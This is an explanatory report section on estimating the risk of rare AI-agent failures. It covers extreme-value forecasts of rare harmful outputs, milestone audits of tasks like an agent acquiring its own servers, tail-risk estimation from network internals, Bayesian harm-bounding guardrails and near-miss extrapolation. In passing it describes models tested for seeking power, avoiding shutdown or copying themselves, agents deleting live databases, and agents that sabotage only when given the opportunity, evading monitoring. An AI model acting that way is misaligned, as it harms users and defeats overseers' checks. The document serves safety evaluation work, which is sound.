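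## Can tests and forecasts stand in for events that have not yet been seen?

A zero-event bound counts all clean sessions the same, whether the agent nearly caused a disaster or never had the means to. Suppose the bookshop's owner had first run the clean-up job 1,000 times on a practice system, and the agent had emptied the wrong database twice. She would know that the job was dangerous, even if the agent had never made that mistake on her real system. Tests and near misses can provide more information about the risk than a clean record, but only with an assumption about how they relate to the real event.

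### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For this request the probability is about 0.1%, so a test with one answer per query would almost always record the request as harmless, even though the model sometimes complies.

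In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method forecasts how high these will be when there are many more queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, for example 1,000 of them.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least that high. This is 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
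4. Fit a straight line to these scores and the logarithms of their shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives roughly the highest score to expect among n queries, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of values above a level falls in a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues have reasons to expect this family, but they still treat it as an assumption and check it against data.

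Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
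| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

With one answer per query, the 1,000 test queries would have far less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the behaviour. A million queries would produce about one harmful answer on average.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They had another model write queries seeking instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They also wrote multiple-choice questions that offered a model the chance to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They asked these questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that fit a model to an application. The table gives the forecasts' average error as a factor. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all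 the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for dangerous instructions | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test queries) | 20-fold | 320-fold |
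| Share of system prompts that lead to a harmful choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. Such errors are large for a safety limit, but small for probabilities that range over many orders of magnitude. The forecasts also have no confidence level, so a developer can't use them as upper bounds the way they can use 3/n.

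Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which testers can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. Harmful advice can take many forms, and a destructive action by an agent can take even more, so testers have to run each query many times to estimate their probabilities. In a smaller trial that did this, with at least 100 answers to each query, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

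Deployments in the experiments had up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test. At that ratio, covering the 95.1 million user requests in the Copilot week would take about 95,000 test requests. Running each one 100 times would take 9.5 million agent runs, each in a realistic copy of a user's system. Even then, 100 runs of a request will usually miss an action whose probability is far below 1%. Testers could save effort by abandoning requests that are clearly not among the riskiest. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested it that far.

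### What a new mix of queries does to the forecast

The method assumes that the test queries and the future ones come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test can miss rare, dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 involves a live database and is far more dangerous than the rest. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none of these. The ten highest scores, and the line fitted to them, would then be based only on safer requests, although 100,000 real requests would include about ten that involve a live database.

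If customers then start to use the agent mainly on live databases, the forecast fails. An analyst could fit a separate line to each class of work and combine them in the new proportions, as with the reweighted bound, but can't fit a line to a class with no test queries. Attackers make this worse because they change their queries when they learn what works. Jones and colleagues suggest using samples of past traffic as test queries and refitting the line while the model is in use, so that a rising maximum gives some warning.

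### Testing a dangerous task in parts

Some catastrophic actions require an agent to complete several difficult steps, such as setting up its own servers and acquiring money to run them. Testers can divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state just before each one. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues did this with a four-milestone task, and two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each. These failures are reassuring because completing the task is the harmful event.

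Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many attempts such a record allows before the risk of completing the whole task exceeds 1%. An attempt means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the calculation at 97.5% confidence is as follows:

1. The four success rates that are compatible with the record and have the largest product are all equal. With 40 failures in total, (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p is about 8.8%.
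2. The chance of passing four milestones in a row is p⁴, or about 6 in 100,000.
3. Among B attempts, a run of four successes can begin in B − 3 places, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × p⁴.
4. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

A computer-assisted proof raises the figure to 185. But if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, not four in a row. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and just over 1% in eleven, so the same record supports only ten attempts. With 169 attempts at this rate, such an agent would almost certainly finish.

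The difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed attempts if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

It isn't always obvious which case applies. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluation, the agent kept some of its progress after restarts because later runs used what an earlier run had left on GitHub.

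The method uses 40 short tests to support the claim that a complete trial succeeds at most 6 times in 100,000. Showing this directly would take about 61,000 trials of the whole task, with the agent failing every one. The method needs far fewer tests because it multiplies the four milestone rates. This requires that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its rate in the audit, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the audit doesn't test it.

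A limit on the average rate at which an agent passes each milestone is not enough. Suppose 8.8% of the systems it works on contain an administrator's password, and the agent passes every milestone in those systems and none in the others. Its average pass rate for each milestone is still 8.8%, but it now completes the whole task within four attempts in 8.8% of systems. That is nearly 1,500 times the 6 in 100,000 obtained by multiplying the milestone rates. The rates can't be multiplied because the successes share a cause.

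The assumption can also fail if the agent learns from its attempts or if the prepared states are harder to work from than the states it would reach by itself. The method also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

Dividing a task into parts also helps only when some parts are hard for the agent. The bookshop's agent read a file, counted rows and ran a command, and it could do each of these almost every time. Testing those steps separately would not have produced a low upper bound on the risk of the accident.

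### Estimating rare events from a model's internals

Another approach is to examine the network itself instead of waiting for it to do something harmful. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed describing the distribution of activations in the first layer, calculating the distribution this implies for the next, and repeating this through to the last layer. The last layer's distribution then gives a probability of catastrophe, even if nobody has found an input that causes one.

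The proposal illustrates this with an output that is catastrophic only if 20 measurements are too high at once. If each is too high one time in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling would find such an event. But if one cause could raise all 20 together, the probability might be as high as 1 in 100, so wrongly assuming independence could make the estimate too low by 38 orders of magnitude.

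At the time, the researchers had not managed to beat importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for how rare those inputs are. They also assumed they had a detector for catastrophic outputs, which they did not know how to build.

The group has since outperformed ordinary sampling in a much simpler setting. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied small, untrained networks with random weights. Their method tracks the activations' averages, how the activations vary together and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. When the probability of an output exceeding a threshold was around 2 in a million, the method estimated it with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. If none of those samples exceeded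 the threshold, the zero-event bound would be 5 in 10,000, about 300 times higher than the actual probability.

The inputs in these experiments followed a known bell curve, unlike text written by users. The method's advantage over sampling when estimating average outputs also shrank as networks got deeper, from a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. Wu and colleagues say the method would not work well throughout training, because training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack. A deployed agent runs on a trained network that is far larger and deeper than the ones tested.

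Work on trained language models is at an earlier stage. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often models with one to four layers would choose a particular next word, at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common, so an event with a probability of one in 100 million could become eight stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to the event, makes varied copies of them and starts the next stage from those copies.

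The new method was more accurate overall than the best earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equally accurate in the two-layer model. The earlier method tends to overestimate rare events because it recombines parts of the activations as if they were independent. It did better than the new method when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, which are the more dangerous error in a safety claim. The new method has its own source of bias because it samples from a fitted approximation of the activations.

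Two other recent papers deal with longer outputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically compare partly written outputs and allocate more samples to those whose activations suggest that the event is near. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large modern models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) is aimed at agents. The ideal measure of how near an event is would be the probability that it eventually happens, but before the model has written its first word, that probability is what the researcher is trying to estimate. The paper therefore uses a substitute measure, which only has to be higher when the event is more likely.

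All these methods estimate how a model behaves on a specified distribution of inputs. To estimate the risk of the bookshop's accident, a researcher would need inputs that contain settings files with the wrong address about as often as real deployments do. Examining the agent could not reveal how many customers have such files.

### Bounding the risk of a single action

A check made just before an action can use the actual settings file, so it doesn't require an estimate of how common such files are. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. A program called a guardrail would block any action whose bound is too high.

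The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory of the world that is still plausible. Suppose the guardrail has two theories about the bookshop, and initially gives 90% to the theory that the address leads to the copy and 10% to the theory that it leads to the live database. After the agent has looked at the tables, these become 99% and 1%. If the deletion is certain to cause harm under the second theory and harmless under the first, the average probability of harm is 1%. But if the second theory still counts as plausible, the bound is 100%, and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

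The guardrail needs a cut-off for plausible theories that will rarely exclude the true one. If the true theory starts with probability P, the chance that misleading evidence ever pushes its probability below δ × P is at most δ. For δ = 5% and P = 10%, the cut-off is 0.5%, so a guardrail that keeps every theory above it has at least a 95% chance of never dropping the true one. The theory of the live database stays in because its probability is 1%.

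This result doesn't require independent observations, which makes it better suited to agents than the usual bounds. A second version, for independent data, doesn't need the first version's cut-off, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. At PocketOS, if all of a guardrail's theories had assumed that the access token could only manage web addresses, the guardrail would have rated the deletion harmless, and the guarantee would not have applied.

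A long list of theories makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game with ten options, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The game had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at first, so a δ of 5% would give a cut-off of about 0.005%. Guardrails with very low cut-offs rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent with high cut-offs. With intermediate cut-offs, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the simple average over all theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

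Small risks also add up over many actions. If each action in the game had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions would be 93%. A guardrail for Copilot that allowed any tool call with a risk of one in a million or less could allow up to 775 harmful calls in the June week.

Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post about the paper, that more computing power could make estimates of the probability of harm more accurate without unlimited data. That would be valuable for events too rare to observe. He also lists what is missing, including efficient ways to calculate the probabilities, a way to turn a written description of harm into something a program can estimate, and protection against agents that learn to exploit the guardrail's errors.

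### From near misses to severe losses

Minor failures are much more common than disasters, so an analyst may hope to forecast the disasters from them, as Bishop did when he used crashes to estimate deaths. Extreme value theory offers a way to do this called the threshold method. The analyst chooses a threshold u, keeps only the losses above it and fits a curve to their sizes. For a wide range of distributions, if u is high enough, the probability that such a loss also exceeds x is approximately

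(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ. Multiplying the probability that a loss above u also exceeds x by the rate of losses above u gives the rate of losses above x, even if nobody has seen one that large. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues use the same idea, with the ten highest scores in place of the large losses.

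For an illustration, take the assumed record of 13.5 million sessions with 40 failures that cost between $10,000 and $100,000 and four that cost between $100,000 and $1 million. One in 11 of the failures above $10,000 also exceeded $100,000. If the losses follow a power law, each further tenfold increase is again 11 times rarer:

1. The fraction of the 44 failures that would exceed $10 million is (1/11)³, or 1 in 1,331.
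2. The expected number of such failures in the record is 44/1,331, or about 0.033.
3. Dividing by 13.5 million sessions gives 2.4 per billion.

The zero-event bound for losses above $10 million is 222 per billion, about 90 times higher than the forecast. But the forecast is an estimate, not an upper limit, and it depends on only four large losses. At 90% confidence, the fraction of failures that exceed $100,000 could be from about 3% to 20%. Because the forecast depends on the cube of that fraction, it could be between 0.1 and 25 per billion.

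The choice of curve matters even more. A curve on which losses become 11 times rarer with every additional $90,000 (ξ = 0), instead of with every tenfold increase, fits the same two counts but makes a loss above $10 million practically impossible. Individual loss sizes would help to distinguish the curves, but only within the range of the data. Lowering the threshold brings in more losses, but small, ordinary failures may then determine the shape of the tail.

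The threshold method fails if severe losses have different causes from minor ones. Suppose all 44 failures came from agents that deleted files they should have kept. Suppose also that one session in 20 million gives an agent access to both a database and its only backup, and the agent destroys both, at a cost of more than $10 million. There is about an even chance that 13.5 million sessions include no such case. The 44 smaller losses would then give a forecast of 2.4 per billion, while the true rate would be about 52 per billion. The zero-event bound of 222 per billion would still hold, because it makes no assumption about why failures happen.

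If OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts and any highest-level events came from the same process, the rule of three would limit highest-level events to about 0.3% of the total. But sabotage by an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity would come from a different process, and might produce no moderate alerts beforehand.

Near misses are more useful when the analyst knows what kept them from becoming disasters. If a backup saved the data each time, the analyst can estimate the rate of deletions from the near misses and multiply it by the probability that the backup fails. At Railway, a record of the deletions that users reversed within the website's 48-hour delay would have shown how often people delete things by mistake and how well the delay works. It would not have shown what would happen when an agent used the API, which had no delay.
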